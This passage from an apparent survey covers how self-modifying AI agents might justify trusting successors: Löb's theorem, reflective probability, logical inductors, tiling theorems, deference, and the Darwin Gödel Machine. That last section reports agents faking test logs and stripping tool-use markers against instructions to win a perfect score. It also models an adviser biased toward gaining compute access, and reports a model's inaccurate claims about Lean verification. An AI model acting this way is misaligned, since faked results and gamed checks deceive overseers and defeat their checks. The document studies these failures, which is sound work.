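| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | Joining, line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Joining, line 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | Introspection |
| 7 | □L → □P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 and the meaning of L |
| 10 | □L | Recording, line 9 |
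| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

S can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can already prove, so if it could prove □P → P for every P, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. The parent's argument fails because it needs step 4 for every action that the successor might take, and S can justify step 4 for an action only if S can also prove directly that the action would achieve the goal. In that case, the parent's trust in the successor adds nothing. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

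### Trusting an assistant

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the obstacle arises even with a successor that takes no actions. Suppose an agent may open a valve once it has proved a sentence A, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent can conclude that A is provable but not that A is true, so it has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The proof may even be too long to write out, although a short argument shows that it exists.

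The designers could solve both problems by letting the agent open the valve after proving either A or "A is provable". But this rule doesn't cover the case where the agent can prove the sentence "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either part, even though proving that sentence should be enough for action.

The agent may also need a general claim, "A(n) holds for every n", when it can prove only that each instance is provable. Weaver proves that no consistent system S can always infer the general claim from "every instance is provable". Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof in S of 0 = 1". S can prove that every instance is provable by considering two cases. If n is not such a code, a mechanical check will confirm it. If n is such a code, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If S could then infer the general claim, it would prove its own consistency,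 which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The agent also cannot delete the words "is provable" wherever they occur. Peano arithmetic proves the true sentence "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent". Deleting the reference to proof turns this into "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it is inconsistent", which is false.

### Successors with weaker systems

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system than its parent's. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic, let S₁ add the principle that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same principle about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, because step 4 then concerns S₂, which S₃ can prove sound. That successor can approve one that uses S₁, which can in turn approve one that uses S₀. The last agent cannot approve a successor this way, because S₀ cannot prove that any of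 these systems is sound.

Starting at a higher level only delays the agent's arrival at S₀. An agent that starts a million levels up and replaces itself once a second gets there in less than twelve days. Each new version is also able to prove less than the one before, although self-improvement is meant to make the agent more capable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two constructions that avoid this descent. Each gives an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify building the next, and none falls below a fixed level of proving power. One of them, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the definite level with an unspecified number κ. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no agent in the sequence discovers that κ is too small for it to continue, because it never discovers anything about κ and can always approve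 another agent like itself. Weaver found both constructions clever but thought they depended on a non-standard way of reasoning about numbers, which he suspected was unavoidable.

### Assertible sentences

Weaver's own proposal replaces truth with *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. He accepts *capture*, the principle that if A, then A is assertible. He rejects *release*, the principle that if A is assertible, then A, because accepting release would mean endorsing every justification at once, including those that rely on release.

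The liar paradox shows why release must be dropped. Let M be the sentence "M is not assertible". If M is true, capture makes it assertible, which contradicts M, so M is false. With release, the falsity of M would imply that M is not assertible. But that is what M means, so M would be both true and false. Dropping release would not be enough in ordinary logic, because there the falsity of M would imply that M is assertible. Weaver therefore uses a weaker logic for claims about assertibility, in which "A or not A" is not always available.

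A system with these rules can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver includes an axiom that all the other axioms are assertible, and capture makes this extra axiom assertible too. If A and "if A then B" are both assertible, so is B. It follows, one line at a time, that every line of every proof is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the system never infers A from "A is assertible".

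The designers then add a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The agent with the valve may now act if the assistant has proved A, because A is then assertible. The rule also covers the either-or sentence and the general claim, because if every instance is assertible, so is the general claim.

The security of this arrangement comes from outside the agent. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the extended system will never prove a false arithmetical sentence or prove that such a sentence is assertible. It isn't enough for the original arithmetic to be consistent. If the designers mistakenly used Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", their system would be consistent even though the axiom is false. The extended system would then prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, and hence that every sentence is, so the agent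 would have permission to do anything.

Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder, because the parent has to endorse all the successor's future judgements at once. One option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying system means putting some of its own code off limits. Otherwise Weaver weakens what each agent has to prove. The parent must show that its action will make the goal assertible κ₁ times over, where "twice over" means that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. The successor must show the same with κ₂, the next agent with κ₃, and so on, with these axioms:

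κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

If the successor proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over, the parent can conclude that this result is assertible. The goal is then assertible κ₂ + 1 times over, which is the parent's standard.

Any finite number of these axioms can be true together. For example, the three shown are true if the four numbers are 3, 2, 1 and 0. A proof can use only finitely many axioms, so the list never produces a contradiction. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy the entire list, because a whole number cannot go down by one forever. The parent is allowed to build an endless line of successors by reasoning about a number that would ordinarily reach zero. It also never proves that the goal will be achieved, only that this is assertible many times over.

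### Knowledge without introspection

Logicians also use □ for "the agent knows". The most widely used logics of knowledge include counterparts of recording, joining and introspection, so Löb's derivation works in them for any agent that can think about sentences such as L. These logics also include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true (□P → P). This axiom supplies line 1 of the derivation for every P, so the agent knows every sentence, including contradictions.

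*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) keeps this truth axiom but drops introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. This removes line 6 of the derivation. The paper presents two such logics, which differ in when an agent may hold a belief. The first requires that the agent's beliefs not rule out that the belief amounts to knowledge, while the second requires only that what the agent knows not rule this out.

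Dropping introspection doesn't protect these logics from a simpler paradox that doesn't use it. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true by the truth axiom, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know D. Since this is what D means, we have proved D. But both logics keep the rule that the agent knows every theorem, so the agent knows D, which is a contradiction.

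Ahrenbach's logics are consistent as long as the language contains no sentence like D. But Ahrenbach rejects the same restriction as a way to rescue the older logics, because people can understand such sentences and advanced AI systems will too. An agent that reasons about itself therefore needs a further restriction, either on what it can express or on the truth axiom.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

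Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. If "A is true" were equivalent to A for every sentence A, the sentence "this sentence is not true" would be true exactly when it was not. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability and obtained a result that *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls a loophole in this theorem.

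They proved that there is a coherent assignment of probabilities, P, to sentences that may themselves mention P, with the following property for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

Suppose P(A) is 0.7. Then P gives probability 1 to the claim that P(A) is between 0.69 and 0.71, to the claim that it is between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and so on for any margin of error, however small.

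The margin prevents a paradox. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is below 0.5". If P(H) were below 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is H itself, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to H being false, so P(H) would be 0. P(H) must therefore be exactly 0.5. P assigns probability 1 to P(H) being extremely close to 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to its being below 0.5. A logical inductor's prices approach the same value for sentences of this kind, and in both cases the proof relies on a fixed-point theorem.

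The same example shows that the result doesn't let an agent rely on its own probabilities. To do so, the agent would want the probability of H, given that P(H) is below 0.5, to be below 0.5 as well. But if P(H) is below 0.5, then H is true, so that conditional probability is 1. An agent that applied the result to a successor would face the same gap between "my successor considers this improbable" and "this is improbable". No program can compute P either, because no program can have coherent credences in all of arithmetic. The result shows that an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs can be almost exact without contradiction, but it doesn't supply a rule for approving successors.

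### Proofs of limited length

Real machines can search only for proofs up to some length, but a version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch proved in 2016 applies to them too. Write □ₖA for "S has a proof of A with at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a statement about a number k. Suppose S proves that, for every k above some threshold, □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]. Then for every sufficiently large k, S proves φ[k] in at most k symbols. A system that could prove its own bounded proofs reliable in this sense, for every statement φ, would again be able to prove falsehoods.

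For a single sentence A and a fixed k, S can always prove □ₖA → A. If A has a proof of at most k symbols, S proves A. If not, S can prove that □ₖA is false by a check of every string of up to k symbols. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so the parent would save no effort by trusting its successor in this way.

Critch's proof assumed that S can confirm a proof with another proof whose length grows only in proportion to the original's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem for one specific system, in which the confirming proof's length may grow as fast as the 16th power of the original's. This is enough because the argument only needs to confirm proofs whose length is a fixed power of log k, and the 16th power of such a length is still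 much smaller than k when k is large. The team checked the result in Lean, where this step took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

"Sufficiently large" could still mean very large. If we ignore constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 2¹⁰⁸. The argument therefore gives no guarantee for searches that a computer could carry out, although the true threshold may be much lower.

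The theorem can also help agents that read each other's code to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. DupocBot is a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, in at most k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is a short enough proof that two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other, both will find it and cooperate. S can prove this conditional statement, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists when k is large, and the two copies cooperate.

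The same mechanism can lead an agent to make a bad choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of what each choice would earn, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. If the agent proved the claim "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing", it would take the $5. The second half of the claim would then be true, because an "if … then" sentence with a false "if" part is true. So the claim is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

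Duclaux and colleagues found a similar problem in a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and two co-authors had expected it to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, but it defects against every opponent once k is large enough. These failures don't depend on a false axiom, so an agent that acts only on sound proofs can still choose badly.

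### Proofs about the outside world

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers it difficult to prove ethical properties of AI systems and recommends estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it. A system could do this by testing each change or by comparing expected utilities, which is the approach to approving successors in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Hibbard also argues that people cannot fully state their values as rules, so AI systems should learn them statistically. If a system learns about its surroundings and its values from data, a proof about the consequences of an action can be no more secure than the data behind the proof's axioms.

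In Schmidhuber's example, a Gödel machine might prove that a particular input will appear within 15,597 steps with a probability above 998/1,000 in any environment its axioms allow. If the designers have a credence of 0.9 that the real environment is one of these, the theorem justifies a credence of at least 0.9 × 0.998, or about 0.898, that the input will appear in that time. A proof that the input is certain to appear would raise this minimum only to 0.9. Better data about the environment could raise it much further.

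This is a strong objection to treating a proved successor as a safe one, but proof is still useful. Some properties that a parent must check, such as whether a new proof checker accepts only valid proofs, depend very little on the environment. Errors in these properties can also accumulate. If a system rewrites itself 500 times and each rewrite has an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing a logical error, the chance that none does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. Proof can prevent these errors as long as the axioms about the hardware and software are correct. It cannot rule out a mistaken assumption about the environment, which every successor may inherit and which may cause no harm until one of them acts in surroundings that the original data did not cover.

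## An agent that trusts its successor on expected value

An agent that cannot prove a successor safe could still approve it by comparing expected utilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which stops a system from proving that its own proofs are reliable, does not carry over to probabilities. Write P(Q) for the probability that a system S assigns to a sentence Q. The counterpart of Löb's theorem would be:

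If S proves "if P(Q) is at least 0.9, then Q", then S proves Q.

Armstrong's counterexample takes Q to be "0 = 1". S can refute this sentence, so it can prove that the negation has a probability above 0.99. If S can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, it can prove that P(0 = 1) is below 0.01. S can then prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If the counterpart of Löb's theorem held, S would have to prove 0 = 1. The same argument doesn't work with proofs in place of probabilities, because S cannot prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

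The usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails at the introspection step. From "P(L) is at least 0.9", S can conclude only that P assigns probability 1 to P(L) being above a number just below 0.9, such as 0.8999, but the derivation requires exactly 0.9.

This removes an objection to probabilistic trust but doesn't give an agent any reason to trust its successor. The counterexample shows only that S can rule out high probabilities for contradictions, but a parent needs to know whether actions that its successor rates highly will turn out well. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) announced the related result about probabilities that refer to themselves, and in it Yudkowsky said that nobody had yet worked out whether that result solved the problem of approving successors. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not prove a positive result either.

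Losing Löb's theorem also has a cost, because programs such as DupocBot rely on it to cooperate. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* considers a substitute. Payor's lemma is that if S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x, where □x again means "S proves x". The proof is short:

1. S proves x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. So S proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. From this and the assumption, S proves □x → x.
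4. So S proves □(□x → x).
5. From this and the assumption, S proves x.

None of these steps uses introspection, so the lemma is a natural candidate for a probabilistic version. The post proves one but leaves open whether its assumptions are reasonable.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a condition on what people should believe about their own later credences. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) states his *reflection principle* like this, where P₀ is a person's credence now and P₁ their credence at some later time:

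P₀(A | P₁(A) = q) = q

The present credence is therefore an average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. The commuter about to look out of the window has a credence of 0.20 in snow. Seeing snow would raise the credence in a late train to 0.75, and seeing none would lower it to 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. The weighted average is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.25, which is the commuter's present credence in a late train.

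Anyone who plans to conditionalize on an observation satisfies the principle automatically. But the principle is unreasonable for people who expect their judgement to get worse. Someone who knows that after five drinks they will be 95 per cent sure they can drive safely should not be 95 per cent sure of it now.

A logical inductor changes its prices by computing and by seeing new proofs, so it needs a separate argument. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, as n grows, its price for a sentence on day n approaches the price it expects, on day n, to set on a chosen later day. Suppose today's price is 40 cents and the expected later price is 60 cents. A trader could buy a share for 40 cents and sell a promise to pay the later price for 60 cents. On the later day, the trader sells the share at that day's price and uses the money to keep the promise. The trader gains 20 cents whatever the later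 price is, and no trader can keep making such gains forever against a logical inductor.

They also proved a version of the reflection principle. Roughly, today's price of φ, conditional on its later price exceeding p, is at least about p. For example, suppose the claim that φ will cost more than 95 cents next month is priced at 20 cents today. Then today's price for "φ is true and will cost more than 95 cents next month" must be at least about 0.2 × 95 = 19 cents, even if φ looks unlikely today.

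The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "exceeds p" with a weight w. The weight is 0 if the later price is at most p and 1 if it is above p + δ, and it rises steadily in between. Write E for today's expected value, and count φ as 1 if true and 0 if false:

E(φ × w) ≳ p × E(w)

The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to 0 as the days pass. The weight must be gradual because of sentences such as "the later price of this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so today's price given that information should be about 0, but a sharp condition would require it to be at least 0.5. With a gradual weight, an inductor can trust its later prices in general and still recognise that they will be wrong in such a case.

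The same question arises for heuristic estimators, proposed programs that estimate quantities from formal heuristic arguments. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) argue that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. One property they ask for, *iterated estimation*, resembles the averaging rule. Suppose an estimator puts the sum of three unknown terms, each +1 or −1, at 0, and is about to learn the first term. Its next estimate will be +1 or −1, and these average to its current estimate of 0. If somebody showed it only the terms that were +1, its estimates would rise every time, and it should be able to predict the error. Christiano and colleagues found barriers to building an accurate estimator with such properties in two test problems, so it is still unclear whether estimators could trust themselves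 in this way.

The inductor's self-trust requires neither a proof of soundness nor a prediction of what the later prices will be. However, it holds only in the long run, applies only to later prices of the same inductor, and concerns beliefs rather than actions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between $5 and $10. If its prices imply that taking the $10 would earn nothing, it never takes the $10. A trader who knows better can profit only when the agent does take it, so nothing corrects the mistake, and the agent could keep taking the $5 even if it trusted every later price.

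### Trust as having no wish to modify

Demski and colleagues therefore define trust in terms of action. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications. A property tiles if the agent's earlier stages trust its later stages. The definition also applies between people and AI systems. An AI that trusts people does not want to interfere when they try to shut it down.

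They adopt Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose choices the parent cannot predict in detail. A novice can expect a chess master to win without knowing any of the moves, and a novice who could predict every move would play as well as the master. A parent must likewise rely on general facts about how its successor decides.

Many ordinary agents fail to trust themselves. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of handing over the $10 has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But an agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because handing over the $10 would then gain it nothing. Before the toss, the same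 agent would have paid up to $45 for a device that forced it to hand over the $10.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. An updateless agent judges every action by its expected utility under its original credences, so after heads it pays the $10 without needing the device. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole *policy*, a list with one response for every possible observation.

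An agent that chooses each action separately can miss the best policy. In one example, an agent presses a button twice, choosing red or green each time, and forgets its first choice before making its second. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it has credence r that the other press is red, pressing green has an expected value of $10 × (1 − r) and pressing red has an expected value of $5 × r. A UDT 1.0 agent therefore presses red whenever r is above 2/3, although pressing green twice is the best policy.

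### The tiling theorems

The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1 and assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. An environment that punished agents for the programming language they are written in would be unfair. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment could also punish agents for not modifying themselves.

The theorem is that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof replaces any self-modifying policy, for example "on Monday, rewire my circuits so that I turn left on Tuesday", with one that only pretends to self-modify, "on Monday, pretend to rewire my circuits, and on Tuesday, turn left". The two policies look the same from outside, so by policy fairness they have the same expected utility.

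Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once, so no stage of the agent has to trust another. Such planning is also impractical because, with two possible responses to each of 30 observations, there are about a billion policies to compare.

Their next theorem covers UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called *policy coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses, judged separately, is also at least as good as the agent's corresponding response. Suppose the agent strictly prefers to rewire itself on Monday. Replacing the rewiring with pretence gives an equally good policy, as before. By policy coordination, pretending on Monday is at least as good as rewiring, which contradicts the strict preference.

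The button game shows what policy coordination excludes. Pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but an agent that expects the other press to be red judges green to be worse. The authors complain that their result comes almost entirely from their assumption. The agent trusts itself because they assumed it judges its own decisions to be good, not because of how it makes them. I think this criticism is right, and it makes the theorem more useful as a description of what can go wrong than as a reason for trust.

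Their main theorem replaces policy coordination with assumptions about the agent's reasoning. For the robot that may rewire itself on Monday, they are:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Rewiring fixes only one other response, and cannot force further rewiring |
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire, given that the robot turns left on Tuesday |
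| Faith in joint argmax | If the robot knows only that Tuesday's response will belong to the best pair of responses, it expects at least as much as if it knew which pair that was |
| Action coordination | The response that looks best for Tuesday on its own also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The robot is certain that it will choose Tuesday's response by the UDT 1.0 rule, but need not know which response that is |

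The proof compares rewiring with the robot's ordinary actions on Monday, those that involve no self-modification:

1. By fine-grained fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending on Monday and turning left on Tuesday.
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action on Monday and a response on Tuesday.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the robot can expect at least as much from its best ordinary action on Monday if it knows only that Tuesday's response will belong to the best pair.
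4. By action coordination, that response is the one that looks best on its own.
5. The robot already knows that it will choose this response, so the condition adds nothing to what it knows.

Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday. The result is consistent with the Vingean principle, since the robot never needs to know what it will do on Tuesday. An appendix proves a variant that simplifies faith in joint argmax but requires the robot to be certain that learning one response would never change which other response is best.

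Faith in joint argmax is still a strong assumption. Suppose the robot values turning left on Tuesday at 0.6 and turning right at 0.5, but is unsure which its calculation will favour. Suppose also that learning which one it favours wouldn't change those values. If the robot gives left a probability of 0.7, it expects 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 from leaving the choice to its calculation, so it would expect to gain 0.03 by rewiring itself to turn left. The assumption rules out this case. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

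A logically omniscient robot would know that its calculation comes out in favour of left, so it would expect the full 0.6. The theorems also assume that the agent's credences, including those about its own calculations, are coherent, but no program can have coherent credences in all of arithmetic.

The limit to one changed response is also severe. The authors expect that later work can relax it but cannot remove all limits, because a learning agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

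### Attempts to do without omniscience

An updateless agent that takes its credences from a logical inductor's prices can run into trouble, because it acts on its original credences and an inductor's first prices can be almost anything. If the first day's price for "the googolth digit of π is odd" were 99 cents, the agent might keep betting on odd after computing that the digit was even. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which the agent changes some probabilities without fully updating on its evidence.

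Demski and colleagues use a variant of the coin game to show when updating is right. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent sees several practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability h of heads. It should then pay if $100 × (1 − h) is more than $10 × h, which is true when h is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every series of practice tosses the agent could have seen, the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw. By analogy, an agent should normally act on its latest calculations, unless something else in its situation depends on what it would have done without them.

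The agent also needs a list of possible observations, and for a thinker learning mathematics each observation is an entire state of belief. A sentence that lists all of an inductor's current prices is longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat extended the prices to such long sentences, so each day's price changes can be treated as conditionalization. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would give a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

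An earlier result for logical inductors avoided omniscience and showed that, under certain conditions, an inductor eventually trusts its own choices over those of any efficient program for a fixed number of steps. But the inductor must be able to work out the program's actions in advance, so the result does not meet the Vingean principle. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* refers to a successor by its code instead of listing its actions.

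*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) is a preliminary note on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics. It first weakens the assumption of faith in joint argmax by allowing it to fail by a small amount ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, so the conclusion also fails by at most ε. In the robot's case, rewiring could be better than the best ordinary action by at most 0.03.

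The note then argues that this gap shrinks for bounded rational inductive agents, which learn from the rewards they receive, because its average over all rounds approaches 0. But large gaps could still recur forever. If the gap were 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all others, its average over the first 10,000 rounds would be only 0.01. A low average is reassuring when mistakes are frequent and each does little harm, but much less so for an agent that may get one chance to rewrite itself permanently, since that chance could come in a round when the gap is large.

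The note also has to assume that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in another. The following values show why:

| | Left on Tuesday | Right on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Action A on Monday | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Action B on Monday | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Action A is better whatever happens on Tuesday. But if the agent believes that A is always paired with right and B with left, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B.

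The note offers two ways to drop this assumption. The first is to require that the agent's chosen action be best whatever it does in the other situation, but the agent may then settle for a result that is not the best available. The second is for the agent to commit to keep trying every pair of actions, at a rate that shrinks towards 0. It can test a modification without irreversibly changing its own code, by pretending to make the modification and then acting as it would have required. This method assumes that the average reward from each pair stays the same over time, and it doesn't help an agent that decides only once. I also think a commitment to try every pair could be unsafe, because some pairs could do permanent damage in the outside world.

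### When one inductor should trust another

The proofs in the 2026 note also rely on the agent and its successor sharing one set of prices. A successor with its own inductor would have its own prices, and the note leaves that case open. Demski's main question is now a version of that case. He asks when an inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another representing the progress of AI. He has put updateless choice aside to model something closer to what happens at the leading AI companies.

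In *what comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski describes work with Anson Berns that adapts a philosophical paper on deference, *Deference Done Better*, to logical inductors. A simple decision shows how trust in an adviser's estimates can justify letting the adviser choose. Suppose a person can accept a project of uncertain value or take a sure 0.4. An AI adviser will estimate the project's value, and the person's own credences are:

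| AI's estimate | Probability | Expected value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 or below | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Always accepting the project is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. Letting the AI accept it only when its estimate is above 0.4 is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. In general, deferring to the AI is at least as good as always accepting or always rejecting if the person expects the project to be worth at least 0.4 when the estimate is above 0.4, and at most 0.4 otherwise. This condition has the same form as an inductor's trust in its later prices, but applies to someone else's estimates.

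The condition may hold for some decisions and fail for others. Suppose the AI overrates proposals that give it more access to computers, so that the ones it rates above 0.4 are worth only 0.3 on average. Deferring on proposals of this kind is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34, which is less than the sure 0.4. A good record on ordinary projects would not reveal this bias.

Demski lists several gaps between the model and reality. The model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of a bank run that causes one. It also describes what an AI should be trained to do, without showing that training would produce an AI that does it. The mathematics is provisional too. Demski and Berns worked mostly through Claude and asked it to verify the results in Lean, but at the time of the post Demski had not read the formal theorem statements. When he questioned Claude about them, he had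 several times found large gaps between its claims and what Lean had verified. He was rewriting the results by hand to make sure he understood them.

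## An automated check that accepts or rejects changes to an AI system

A Gödel machine must prove that a change to its code is worthwhile. Today's systems that rewrite their own code instead run the changed version on test problems and use the score to decide what to do with it. The best-known of these systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025).

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The machine starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the program around it changes. Each round has four steps:

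1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

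This check is lenient, because an agent that scores lower than its parent can still join the archive and be modified to produce new agents. The leniency helped, since two of the changes leading to the best agent had lowered the score, and a version of the machine that always built on its latest agent did worse.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks the agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The new features included more precise file editing and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. These features also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the machine had not used. With it, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5 per cent.

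Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* also describes an agent that wrote a fake log of tests it had never run, and later treated the log as evidence that its code had passed. The researchers then asked the machine to fix this problem and scored its attempts. Their scoring program relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the language model's own text, the model was only imitating a tool.

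One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 after two changes by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Another scored 1.67 by honestly fixing part of the problem. A check that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that cheated. The agents could not see the scoring code, and Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when it was visible.

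### What later systems changed

The Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) addresses a weakness in how the Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the agent with the best score may not have the most potential to improve. The newer machine therefore estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before it edits any code, whereas earlier systems looked at a single attempt. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the agent and the procedure that modifies it into one program, so the system can rewrite that procedure too.

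Scores have continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a result of 78.3 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, but with a different language model, so it is unclear from this figure how much the self-improvement procedure contributed. Another system on its list, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that such systems can retain useful changes and sometimes improve how they produce later ones, but finds no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

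### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser and colleagues asked whether any gate could avoid all mistakes. They define a gate as a program that takes the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, always stops, and either accepts or rejects q. Each agent has a true score, which may be impossible to compute, and q is an improvement if its true score is higher than p's. A *sound* gate accepts only improvements, and a *complete* gate accepts every improvement.

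Their first theorem is that no gate is both, even for a very simple score. Let a program score 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let it score 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, we can write a program q that runs the gate on p and q itself, then does the following:

| Gate's decision on q | Output of q | Score of q | Gate's mistake |
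|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a change that is not an improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected an improvement |

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Turing's program D uses the same self-reference to contradict a program that predicts whether other programs will stop.

Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that can read the code of the program generating the proposals. It must return an improvement if the proposals include one, and otherwise report that it found none. Such a searcher is impossible too, even though it only has to find one improvement rather than judge every proposal. Given any q, we could write a generator that proposes q once and then proposes p forever. The searcher would return q exactly when q is an improvement, so we could use it as a sound and complete gate.

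Letting the gate toss coins does not help either. If such a gate made the right decision with probability at least 2/3 on every proposal, an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the theorem rules out. The theorem also covers a gate that calculates a credence for each change and accepts any change whose credence is above some threshold, because such a gate is still a program that always stops.

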